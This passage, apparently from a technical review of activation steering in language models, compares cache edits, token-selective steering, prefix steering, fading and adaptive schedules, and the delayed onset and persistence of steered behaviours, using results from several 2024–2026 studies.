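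Even successful steering could change the topic of a sentence. When asked for any sentence, Llama described a sunset over the ocean without steering, but began "I am a 25-year-old woman who has been a vegetarian" when steered towards the present tense. The topic changed less in the copying and tense-changing tasks, where the prompt fixed most of the content. Steering aspect in Qwen's free sentences made text quality collapse, even at the setting with the most successes. Sampling words at random instead of always taking the most likely one did not reliably prevent degeneration.

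### Editing the cache once

The cache edit that Belitsky and colleagues use to make models reason step by step works as follows:

1. They build pairs of prompts. Both prompts contain solved example questions followed by a new question, but only one shows the reasoning behind the solutions. At every layer, they record the key and value of the final prompt token, and average the differences over all pairs. This gives two vectors per layer, S_K and S_V.
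2. They run the model normally on the user's prompt, which fills the cache.
3. At every layer, they edit the stored entries of one token: K ← K + c_K·S_K and V ← V + c_V·S_V, where c_K and c_V are the strengths.
4. The model generates its answer from the edited cache, with no further edits.

The edited token has to come before the position where the model predicts its first new word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The model makes its first prediction at this extra token, which attends to the edited one.

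Editing the stored keys and values is meant to avoid the build-up that ordinary steering causes across layers and from token to token. The model does not recompute layer 14's stored entries from layer 13's, so an edit at one layer leaves the stored entries at other layers unchanged. The number of edits also does not grow with the length of the answer.

Some amplification is still possible, although Belitsky and colleagues say that this eliminates it. A new token attends to altered values at one layer, which changes its input to the next layer, where it attends to more altered values. Its own cache entries are then changed too. The model can still be oversteered. When the team used the method to impose an answer format that opens with "Strategy:", half of the outputs repeated that word in a loop. The team had not tuned the strength for this format and suspects that it was too high.

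They compared the method with ordinary steering, which added a difference-of-means vector at every new token. Average accuracy over six models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, was:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Ordinary steering | Cache steering | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
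| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 49.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 50.9% |

Cache steering scored higher than ordinary steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but its average lead was only about one percentage point. Ordinary steering may have trailed partly because its tuning search tried just three strengths at a few middle layers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did about as well as cache steering.

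Behaviour changed more clearly than accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens, compared with 175 with the added sentence. The method also improved the larger Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on harder questions, from 40.4% to 45.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 66.2% to 73.6% on a subset of the MATH benchmark.

Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as running the model unsteered, while ordinary steering took about 15. Adding one vector takes very little computation compared with running the model, so much of the difference probably comes from the software used for ordinary steering.

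Editing keys carries a risk that editing values does not, because many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation lets attention account for distance, but Pustovit (2026) explains in *Knowledge Packs* that combining keys from different positions mixes incompatible rotations. When Pustovit edited both keys and values at α = 1, only 27% of outputs remained coherent.

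Pustovit steered Qwen3 8B towards code that checks for errors by editing only the values in the cache. At α = 2, the score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9, and every output was still valid code. At α = 3, only 20% of outputs were valid, so a small increase in strength can also break the output when the cache is edited only once. The score was 3.67 when the guidance was written in the prompt instead.

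Belitsky and colleagues avoided this breakdown while editing keys, but they steered only one token and used small key strengths. In their tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the best key strength (c_K) was 0.3 and the best value strength (c_V) was about 6. Varying c_K between 0 and 0.4 made little difference to accuracy, so most of the effect probably came from editing the values.

### Choosing tokens during generation

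A method can also steer only some of the generated tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer each token with a fixed probability. This preserved most of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to fluency. The best α rose as the share of steered tokens fell, which fits the idea that the dose depends on both the strength and the number of steered tokens.

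In a follow-up, *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters which tokens receive the vector. They fixed α and the share of tokens steered (the budget), and varied only the rule for choosing those tokens. Their steering vector combined the directions of ten SAE latents that were much more active on text showing the target behaviour than on neutral text.

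Their simpler rule scores each token by the dot product of its residual stream with the desired direction. A high score means the activation already points towards the behaviour. The rule steers only tokens that score below a threshold. The team sets this threshold on separate prompts so that the rule uses the chosen budget.

The other rule also takes account of the recent past. It expresses the score as s_t, the number of standard deviations above or below the typical level, and aims for 0.75. At each token it computes

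shortfall: e_t = 0.75 − s_t

running average: ē_t = 0.8·ē_{t−1} + 0.2·e_t

chance of steering: p_t = p₀ + e_t + 0.2·ē_t, kept between 0 and 1

The team adjusts p₀ to meet the budget. The running average covers roughly the last five tokens, so text that keeps drifting away from the target receives more steering than text with occasional dips. If the shortfall stays at 0.75 for many tokens, the running average also approaches 0.75, and together they add 0.90 to p₀. If the shortfall instead alternates between 0.75 and −0.75, the average stays near zero, and they add only 0.77 at a token with a shortfall of 0.75.

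This kind of feedback could overshoot and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it settles in a simplified linear model if two conditions hold. The correction for one token's shortfall must not exceed the part of the alignment that carries over to the next token, and the weight on the running average must stay below a limit. Some shortfall usually remains even when the feedback settles.

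The team tested the rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards fear or sadness, or away from toxic language. At the smallest budgets, both rules moved the behaviour two to three times as far as random choice did. With about half of the tokens steered, the rule with memory achieved 89–92% of full steering's effect on fear and sadness. The rules differed less at larger budgets, where nearly every token received the vector.

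They also had Gemma answer general instructions while steering it away from toxicity. GPT-5 mini judged whether each steered answer was better than the unsteered one:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, by current score | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, by score and recent past | 23.9 | 56.2% |

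Since α was the same throughout, steering half of the tokens also reduced the total amount of steering. That alone cut perplexity by 11.0 points, and choosing the tokens by score cut it by about 6 more. The experiment did not test steering every token at a lower α, which might also have preserved fluency.

Most of the benefit came from the current score. In a separate test with half of the tokens steered, a constant chance of steering reduced toxicity by 0.12, the current score alone by 0.21, and the score plus the running average by 0.24. Choosing tokens carefully did not make every target harmless. When the team steered half of Gemma's tokens towards fear, the judge preferred the unsteered answers under both rules, though by a smaller margin than under full steering.

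None of these outputs exceeded 256 tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about drift over thousands of tokens. Both rules turn steering of a fixed strength on or off, whereas *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) learns a different strength for each token by imitating the effect of a prompt.

### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a vector for use at a few prompt tokens. They keep the model's weights fixed, add the vector at those tokens, and adjust it to make responses containing the target concept more likely. They don't add it to generated tokens, so it affects the answer mainly through the key-value cache. A difference-of-means vector, by contrast, is computed without considering which tokens it will be added to or how its effect will reach the answer.

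They also train α together with the vector. Earlier methods train only the direction and choose α afterwards, which can take hundreds of sampled responses for every new vector. Training both is delicate because they multiply each other. One training step changes the added vector αv by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

where Δ marks the change in each quantity. If one of these terms is far larger than the others, either α or v does nearly all the learning. Bao and colleagues show that if α learns faster, v must learn proportionally more slowly. For a model whose activations have n entries, they make α's learning rate proportional to √n and v's proportional to 1/√n. They still have to tune the training settings for each layer of a model, but can then reuse them for every concept.

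AxBench tests whether a model can be steered to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in an answer that still follows the user's instruction. On this benchmark, these prompt-only vectors outperformed vectors applied to every prompt and output token. They also better balanced preserving the model's general abilities with withstanding attempts to suppress the concept. With Qwen2.5 32B, they could remain effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

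Prompt edits did much worse in the tense experiment, but the two tasks differ. The tense vectors came from a statistical analysis of activations, were not trained for their effect through the cache, and had to change one particular word. A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge can appear anywhere in the answer, so a weak but lasting influence from the prompt has many chances to take effect.

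## How long steering is kept on

Bao and colleagues trained their vectors specifically for use at the prompt. Another way to steer fewer tokens is to stop adding an ordinary steering vector early. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* hypothesizes that limiting steering to what the concept needs should preserve more of the model's knowledge and reasoning ability. Steering that ends with the prompt also adds no computation while the model generates its answer.

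### Early comparisons on Mistral 7B

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, knew of no earlier study of how best to apply a vector over the course of an answer. They steered Mistral 7B towards another language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese), towards safe or unsafe answers, and towards formal or informal style. They either steered only the step that produces the first token, kept α constant throughout, or lowered it in equal steps to zero:

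αᵢ = α_max · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

where i is the number of the generated token and M is the total.

Steering only the first step usually failed. The answers were safe and formal, but Mistral writes that way without steering, and the language almost never changed. For example, a correct Italian answer to "Name two types of desert biomes" begins with "Due", which means "two". The steered model did write "Due", but that word can also begin an English sentence, and the model continued in English with "Due to the arid climate".

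Constant steering switched the language, but at α = 4 it produced nonsense made of Italian words. Fading the steering linearly from the same starting strength kept the effect and gave lower perplexity. Even with the fade, though, weak steering towards a formal or informal style gave high perplexity.

### Prefix steering

Zhu and Zhu came to a more favourable view of short interventions. They steered four open models, Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, for one token, five tokens or the whole answer. The one-token version edits only the last prompt token. There were five tasks:

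| Task | Desired behaviour | Ability test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuse or respond harmlessly to harmful requests | MMLU-Pro |
| Sentiment | Respond positively to negative text | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | Respond politely to impolite text | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | End a maths solution with the answer in a box | MATH-500 |
| Plain answer | End a maths solution with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 |

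MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. The models could write up to 1,024 tokens per MMLU-Pro question and 4,096 per maths problem, which is long enough for damage from steering to build up.

Zhu and Zhu applied difference-of-means vectors, taken at the last prompt token, in two ways. The first was plain addition, at relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The second, COAST, rotates the residual stream vector to a chosen angle between 10° and 90° from the steering direction, without changing its length. Many vectors have the right length and angle, so COAST picks the one that disturbs other features least.

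They chose the layer and strength using 50 examples that were not in the final test. They picked the setting that produced the most target behaviour while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered ability score. Prefix and full steering used the same layer for a given operator. A language model judged the behaviour without being shown the method or strength.

In a closer study of safety on OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of full steering's effect and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. Steering for longer made the answers only modestly safer and reduced accuracy further. Stronger steering partly made up for a shorter prefix, but under full steering it added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy.

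The pattern was similar across the other models and tasks. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the behaviour and usually balanced it better with ability, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Zhu and Zhu plot these results without a table of scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The results on the two formatting tasks are the most striking, because edits at the start still affected the final line, which comes after all the reasoning and is the only place the steered format appears. The experiments do not show how the effect lasted that long. Prompting worked well for boxed answers and worse for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so the plain-text instruction has to counter that tendency. Steering was also stronger than prompting on safety, while prompting did well on sentiment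 and politeness.

The choice of strengths could have made full steering look worse than it is. In Liu's tests, text from most models became repetitive at a relative strength of about 1.4 to 1.8, and the two control windows began near 0.3. Zhu and Zhu tried nothing between 0.1 and 1, so they may have missed the best strength for plain addition at every token. The COAST angles cover this gap. Adding a vector orthogonal to the stream would produce an angle of 70° at g = 0.36 and 50° at g = 0.84. Short prefixes generally did well with COAST too, so the gap in tested strengths probably does not explain the whole result.

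The selection rule also doesn't count ability above the 80% threshold. A setting with 90% control and 81% of the original ability would be chosen over one with 89% control and 99% of the original ability. Some of the accuracy lost at the chosen settings is therefore due to the rule. But when Zhu and Zhu compared a range of strengths directly on OLMo 3 7B, steering one or five tokens still gave better combinations of safety and accuracy than full steering.

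### When one edited token can replace a prompt token

The argument for stopping steering early compares it to a prompt, which comes only at the start but can guide a whole answer because later tokens attend to it. Zhu and Zhu ask when editing an existing token would have the same effect on attention as adding a token to the prompt.

Consider one attention head at one layer. Let t be the last prompt token and p a token that we could add after it. Let a_t and a_p be the attention weights, before normalisation, that a later token gives them, and let v_t and v_p be their values. Steering t gives exactly the same output as adding p if the steered token has

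weight: a_t′ = a_t + a_p

value: v_t′ = (a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

Suppose each value vector is a single number, with t having weight 1 and value 10, and p having weight 3 and value 2. To match t and p together, the steered token needs weight 1 + 3 = 4 and value (10 + 6)/4 = 4. It then adds 4 × 4 = 16 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight, just as the two tokens would.

A single vector r, added to the residual stream of t, has to produce both changes. Zhu and Zhu construct it in two parts. The first moves the stream a fraction a_p/(a_t + a_p) of the way from t's vector to p's, which sets the value. In the example, that is three quarters of the way, from 10 to 4. The second corrects the weight, using a direction z that changes the attention score but not the value. An exact match is always possible if such a direction exists. This is a mild requirement, because a head's value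 has far fewer entries than the residual stream, so many changes to the stream do not affect it.

The vector r is built for one query, but each new token has a different query. The match still holds if the change in the query is at right angles to both the difference between the keys of p and t and the change that r makes to t's key. In a head with 128-entry keys, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can change without affecting the match. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match holds. Longer prompts and additional steered tokens add constraints, so using the same vector at more positions can make the match more fragile. Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B showed both patterns.

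All of this assumes that the query and the unedited context stay fixed. In a working model, an edit at one layer changes what the next layer receives, including the queries and the streams of later tokens. It can soon change the generated words too, and then the prompted and steered models are no longer continuing the same text. The proofs also leave out normalisation and positional encoding, although the measurements on OLMo included them.

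Another difficulty is that the same vector r must work for every head in a layer. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which each head has a suitable vector but no single vector works for both. Matching each head separately is not always necessary, however, because differences between heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs.

The theorem therefore shows that one edited token can imitate an added prompt token locally, but not that a steered model will behave like a prompted one. The experiments used ordinary difference-of-means vectors, which only partly aligned with the matching vectors.

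### Trading positions for strength

The same analysis gives a rule for replacing several weak edits with one strong edit. Suppose steering adds λr at a set of positions S, and we want to add βr at only one of them, j. Zhu and Zhu show that the matching strength is

β* = λ × (attention weight on all positions in S) / (attention weight on j)

A later token receives the added value in proportion to its attention to the edited position. With λ = 0.1 and a total attention weight of 0.20, the many weak edits contribute 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. A single strong edit at a position with a weight of 0.05 contributes the same amount when its strength is β* = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If that position had a weight of 0.10, β* would be 0.2. When all the weights are equal, β* is λ times the number of positions.

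The two outputs are identical only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding r usually changes the keys too, and the bound on the resulting error contains a term proportional to λ² + β². In the example, that sum is 0.17, and the single strong edit accounts for 0.16 of it. Concentrating many edits in one position therefore makes the error bound looser.

Zhu and Zhu tested the rule on OLMo 3 7B by comparing steering over 128 positions at λ = 0.1 with a single edit at various strengths. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

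The two models may still write different text. Attention weights change with every query, so β* changes from token to token, but a single edit uses one strength for the entire answer. The set S also grows. When the model predicts its first token, full steering has edited only the last prompt token, so β* = λ. After 127 more steered tokens with equal weights, β* would be 128λ. A single edit strong enough to match that later influence would be far too strong at the start.

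The rule also covers only the effect through attention, not the direct effect of full steering on each new prediction. Even a perfect match might be undesirable, since it could reproduce the damage along with the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their steering strengths by testing.

There may also be little room to increase the strength. In tests by Gao and colleagues, steering only the last prompt token broke down at the same α as steering every output token. If steering every token is already near that limit, a much stronger single edit would exceed it. Replacing many edits with one stronger edit is more promising when each of the original edits is well below the limit.

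### Strength that fades

A schedule can lower the strength gradually instead of stopping. Zhu and Zhu compared prefix steering with two such schedules on OLMo 3 7B:

linear decay: α_t = α₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)

exponential decay: α_t = α₀ · e^(−t/τ)

Here t = 0 is the last prompt token and α₀ is the starting strength. Linear decay reaches zero after K tokens, while exponential decay only approaches it. With the paper's setting of τ = 128, exponential decay still has 37% of its starting strength after 128 tokens. Over 512 tokens, its strengths add up to about 126α₀, compared with α₀ or 5α₀ for the short prefixes. This comparison therefore provides little evidence about schedules that fade within a few words.

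Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested a much faster fade. Xie wanted Gemma 2 models to solve arithmetic problems step by step, and steered them with a single SAE latent that was active on prompts with worked examples. Constant steering at a coefficient of 600 made the 2B model repeat "Since", and a coefficient of 200 retained some accuracy but was still not ideal. The replacement was

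α_t = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

where ω and k control how quickly the strength falls. After each addition, Xie rescaled the stream to its original length. With a starting strength of 400 and ω = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Decay exponent | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 400 | 267 | 200 | 133 | 80 |
| k = 3 | 400 | 119 | 50 | 15 | 3.2 |
| k = 4 | 400 | 79 | 25 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

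Slow decay (k = 1 or 2) reduced accuracy. The best results came from faster decay, with k = 3 on GSM8K and k = 4 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. At these faster rates, nearly all the steering happens in the first few tokens.

Xie also tried adding one guiding word in place of steering: "Since" for the 2B model and "to" for the 9B model. The accuracies, counting the last number in the output as the answer, were:

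| Model and test | Unsteered | One word added | Fading steering | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 5.8% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | 39.6% | 42.7% | 42.2% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 22.3% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 64.7% | 67.5% | 68.6% | 80.6% |

One word did almost exactly as well as the fading vector. Much of the benefit of steering here probably came from changing how the answer began. If so, stopping the steering after the first token might have worked too. Both methods did much worse than a prompt with eight worked examples.

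### Strength that adapts to the text

A fixed schedule lowers the strength at the same rate whether or not the behaviour has appeared. Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena and colleagues introduced and Zhu and Zhu abbreviate to DAS, instead compares the next-token probabilities without steering, p⁰, and with strong steering, pˢ. It keeps only the most likely tokens from each and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The strength is then

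α_t = min( Σ p⁰ · ln(p⁰/pˢ), 2 )

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose an English and an Italian word are the only candidates. If the English word has a probability of 90% without steering and 10% with it, the sum is about 1.76, so DAS steers at nearly full strength. Once the answer has begun in Italian, the Italian word might have a probability of 95% without steering and 98% with it. The sum is then about 0.02, and steering nearly stops.

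With DAS, steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Steering towards a language faded once the answer contained a few complete words in that language, and steering towards unsafe answers faded once the model had begun to comply. This suggests that even the linear fade steers too much in the middle of an answer. DAS is more complex than a cutoff because it must compare steered and unsteered predictions at every token.

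Scalena and colleagues also used DAS to impose two properties at once, such as Italian and informality. In most cases it gave the best balance of control and fluency. When given a prompt with examples of both properties, the model mostly wrote in the right language but largely ignored the unsafe or informal style.

Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) uses a classifier's score for the current activation, s, which runs from 0 to 1. In the version that Zhu and Zhu tested, the strength was

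α_t = 12 · (1 − s)

ACT steers a token with a score of 0.25 at strength 9 and one with a score of 0.9 at strength 1.2. It can therefore resume strong steering if the behaviour weakens late in an answer, which steering only a short prefix cannot do.

Neither the adaptive methods nor the fading schedules consistently beat a fixed cutoff on OLMo 3 7B. Several achieved stronger control on particular tasks, but they did not also have better accuracy. Steering one token generally preserved the most ability, while steering five gave more control but lost some ability. A cutoff is also the easiest option for a user who mainly wants to protect accuracy, because it only requires choosing a length and a strength.

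### Behaviours that may need continued steering

Steering only a short prefix of the response suits refusal because the first words can determine whether the model refuses. Other behaviours depend on later words, such as the verb in the tense experiment by Klerings and colleagues.

The failed switch to Italian is a milder case, in which editing a single step was not enough. DAS, however, could reduce its steering after a few complete words. Steering a prefix long enough to establish the language might therefore work where steering one token does not, but Zhu and Zhu did not test language switching.

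Formats that apply to the whole answer may need longer steering. Xie used constant steering to make Gemma 2 9B write without capital letters, which raised the share of correct outputs from 0% to 95.6%. A single capital letter counts as failure. Constant steering towards JSON, a structured data format, succeeded 97.6% of the time. All of these outputs began with "fastjson", but adding that word to the prompt worked less well than steering, so the vector evidently did more than determine the opening, unlike in the arithmetic tests. Xie did not try a fading schedule on these formats, so it is unclear how much of the steering they needed.

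Steering only a prefix also cannot correct the text if it later drifts away from the target. To analyse their feedback rule, Eshraghi and colleagues used a simplified model in which a fraction φ of the alignment with the target carries over from each token to the next. The effect of past steering therefore shrinks to φⁿ of its size n tokens after steering stops. With φ = 0.9, 35% would remain after 10 tokens and 0.5% after 50. A behaviour that faded this way would need steering throughout a long answer. The formatting results show that some behaviours do not fade this way, and the model leaves out any lasting influence of the words already written.

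When steering lasts only one step, its timing also matters. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) delayed such an edit and found that the effect of steering a single SAE latent dropped sharply after the first generated token, while the effect of steering ten latents together weakened gradually. A late edit may have little effect if the model is already close to its final answer.

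Some tasks call for different steering at different stages. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) uses a separate schedule of steering strength for each musical property, which can rise, fall or oscillate. For example, steering can enforce the tempo strongly in the opening and gradually introduce a chord progression later. Zhu and Zhu leave multi-stage tasks and longer answers to future work.

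## Delayed onset, and effects that outlast the steering

A model may write dozens of ordinary tokens under steering before the behaviour appears, which is called late onset. Researchers measure it by leaving steering on and recording when the text changes. The behaviour may also continue after steering has stopped, which is called persistence, and researchers measure this by switching steering off and recording what remains. Steering may also change the model's activations without ever changing the text, in which case the effect can be found only in the activations or the next-token probabilities.

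### When the behaviour first appears

Liu timed the two single-neuron switches described earlier, from addition to multiplication in Llama 3.1 8B and from English to Chinese in Qwen3 4B. Steering stayed on while the models generated text. For each strength, the onset time is the smallest number of tokens within which the behaviour appeared on at least half of twelve prompts.

For arithmetic, no prompt produced a product within the first six tokens at any of thirteen strengths. The product first appeared by the eighth token at every cosine from 0.45 to 0.70, so stronger steering did not make it appear sooner. At a cosine of 0.90, no product appeared because the text had collapsed.

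If stronger steering doesn't shorten a delay, something other than weak steering is causing it. The delay here comes partly from the answer's format. The steered model restates the problem before solving it, as in "3 × 4 = 12", so it writes several tokens before the product.

Liu also found that, before the model had written anything, steering alone did not make the product more likely than the sum. At best, it raised the product from about 3% to about 67% as likely as the sum. The comparison is slightly biased against the product, because products tend to have more digits and longer answers get lower probabilities. Still, when the same model wrote freely, it multiplied. Liu concludes that steering directly causes part of the switch from addition to multiplication and that the model's own writing completes it. This makes sense, since a model that has already written "3 × 4 =" is unlikely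 to add.

The language switch behaved very differently. At cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, the answer was in Chinese from the first token. Near the threshold, the delay grew quickly. As the cosine fell from 0.28 to 0.20, the onset time went from 1 token to 3, 8, 24 and then 96. Relative strength fell from 0.29 to 0.20 over the same range, so reducing the steering by less than a third delayed the switch by 95 tokens. Below a cosine of about 0.18, the model kept writing in English.

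One way to understand these delays is to suppose that the model has the same chance of switching at every token. The observed onset times would then correspond to these chances:

| Onset time (tokens) | Chance of switching at each token |
|---|---|
| 96 | 0.7% |
| 24 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 20.6% |
| 1 | at least 50% |

Liu's models always chose the most likely token, so the element of chance comes from differences between prompts and between positions in the text. Weak steering can succeed only where a Chinese word is already almost as likely as the top choice, and a longer answer contains more such places.

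The chance of switching to Chinese may also grow as the model writes. In an exploratory analysis, Liu found that the preference for Chinese became more sensitive to steering as the model continued its own steered text, but not when Liu supplied a fixed text written without steering. Some of the delay may therefore be the time the text takes to drift towards the switch.

### How test length changes the result

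Testing only the first token would put the threshold for Chinese at a cosine of about 0.28, while testing 96 tokens would put it at 0.20. The one-token test would also miss the arithmetic switch completely. The lower edge of the control window (the range of strengths that change the behaviour without breaking the text) therefore depends on how long the model writes.

The delay matters most when someone wants to show that a weak dose is harmless. At a cosine of 0.20, a typical answer would still be in English after 32 tokens, so a test of that length would end before the answer switched languages.

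Short tests can also make steering look successful before the model has produced the intended output. Liu searched Llama 3.1 8B for a neuron that would turn a prose answer into JSON. He scored 57,344 neurons by how much they favoured an opening bracket as the first token, then had the model write with the best candidates. One neuron produced an opening brace on half of its prompts, but none produced valid JSON on more than a quarter of prompts.

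Liu recommends matching the length of the test to the behaviour. Researchers often won't know the right length in advance, but they can score one long output at several cut-offs. If steering stays on and the model always picks the most likely token, the first eight tokens of a long run are the same as those of a separate eight-token run.

### Changes that never reach the text

Just below its threshold, the language neuron still rotates the residual stream by about 10 degrees at every token, but the answer stays in English. If the model sampled its words instead of always choosing the most likely one, an occasional Chinese word might reveal the change.

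Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how little an internal edit can do. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They tried to restore the correct behaviour by using a steering vector to edit the last prompt token's activations at one layer. They computed this vector by averaging attention outputs over prompts with correct examples.

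The same prompts with correct examples showed how far the activation would normally move. When Shih and colleagues scaled the steering vector to that distance, almost nothing happened. They compared each effect with that of replacing the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one:

| Edit | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
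| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Replace the activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

In Qwen, the full replacement made the correct answer about 80 times more likely relative to the alternative. The natural-sized steering vector made it about 3% more likely, which would change the output only if the two answers were almost tied. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

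Even the exact activation from a correct prompt had little effect when Shih and colleagues inserted it at only one layer. Later layers still processed the shuffled examples, which may have counteracted the change. The team chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere. The results still show that a measurable change in an activation, even in the right direction, is poor evidence that the text will change.

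### What remains after steering stops

Liu also turned the two neurons off partway through and let the models continue. The arithmetic switch mostly disappeared, persisting in one to four of the twelve prompts (0.08 to 0.33). The language switch persisted in ten to twelve (0.83 to 1.0).

There are two obvious explanations for why the Chinese persists after steering stops. Steering might have moved the model into an internal state that maintains itself, or the model might be continuing the Chinese text already in its context.

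To test the second explanation, Liu gave the unsteered model an opening in Chinese. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when the opening came from an ordinary English answer. These runs involved no steering, so the cache could not contain any trace of it, and the words of the opening alone were enough to make the model continue in Chinese.

Liu also steered in the opposite direction and interprets the result as further evidence that the generated text sustains the effect, but gives no figures for that test. Liu calls the effect "in-context momentum". Liu also sees the onset times as evidence for this explanation, because the delay grew smoothly near the threshold, as it would at a gradual boundary. A self-maintaining switch would more likely have one threshold for turning on and a lower one for turning off.

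In the test with the Chinese opening, the text alone kept 11 of 12 answers in Chinese. This shows that text is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the cache, because there was almost no room for the cache to add anything. A behaviour that the text sustains less reliably would give a better test.

The reason arithmetic reverted is also unclear, because Liu does not say how many tokens the model wrote before steering stopped. If steering stopped before the multiplication sign appeared, the text contained nothing that would make the model multiply. If it stopped afterwards, the model must have abandoned a calculation it had already begun. The contrast between the two behaviours may therefore depend partly on when steering stopped, and it doesn't establish that arithmetic switches are always short-lived.

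### What one edit leaves for the next token

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* describes a more direct test on Llama 3.1 8B, which steers one token and examines the model's activations at the next. The model processed a prepared text one token at a time, and steering acted at layer 16. Sparse autoencoders at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 then measured how close the activations were to those of a target type of question. The test covered 200 texts with four steering positions.

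The edit reached the higher layers of the same token. The distance to the target changed smoothly with α at all five layers, and the best α was similar throughout. The curve for the next token, measured at layer 16, looked almost the same, but this is not evidence of persistence because each measurement averaged the last four tokens and still included the edited one. The paper concludes that the real carry-over appears to be small and that a lasting effect requires repeated steering.

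The experiment can't support such a general conclusion, because it measured carry-over at layer 16, where the cache could not produce any. An edit made after layer 16 changes the stored keys and values only in the layers above it. The next token's activation at layer 16 depends only on layers up to 16, which still have their original entries, so if the text is fixed, that activation is exactly the same with or without the edit.

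In a second version, the model continued from the token it chose under steering instead of the prepared one. This version could detect an effect carried by the text, and the effect it found was also small. But it measured the average effect of replacing one token, diluted by three other tokens in the same measurement. Most words change little about what follows, so this average can be small even though an opening such as "Sorry" can determine the whole answer.

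A fairer test would measure at layers 20 to 31, at least four tokens after the edit. By then the average would no longer include the edited token, so any remaining difference would have to come through the cache or the text.

### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

Shih and colleagues tested whether the effect of a steering vector can outlast the vector from one layer to the next within a single token. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned the vector into some representation of the task, the steered answer should remain after the subtraction.

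The experiment used eight vectors per model, built from four word tasks, and seven per model had a clear effect. Subtracting the vector at an early layer removed that effect in all fourteen cases. Much of the effect survived only when the vector was subtracted at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison vectors had begun to affect the answer well before those layers, so this survival is not clear evidence that the model had stored the task.

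The model therefore seems to depend on the vector itself through most of its layers. This is not a problem in ordinary steering, because a vector added to the residual stream stays there unless later layers cancel it. The test gives little evidence about whether an effect can last through a paragraph, because it acted on the last prompt token and scored short answers, often only a word.

### Whether short prefixes contradict these results

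If one edit barely affects the next token, the success of short prefixes seems hard to explain. Zhu and Zhu steered as little as one token and could still change the format of a final answer that came after all the reasoning.

The conflict mostly disappears once we separate the three routes by which steering acts. The direct push affects only the prediction made at the steered token. The subtraction test concerns this route, and it shows that the push fails if the vector is removed too early. Prefix steering never removes the vector, so it passes through all the remaining layers, each of which stores keys and values that reflect it. The one-token test measured at the layer of the edit, so it could not detect those altered keys and values at the next token.

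Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that altered entries can matter a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each state included a letter that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the internal representation of one of these letters at layer 12, leaving the written letter unchanged.

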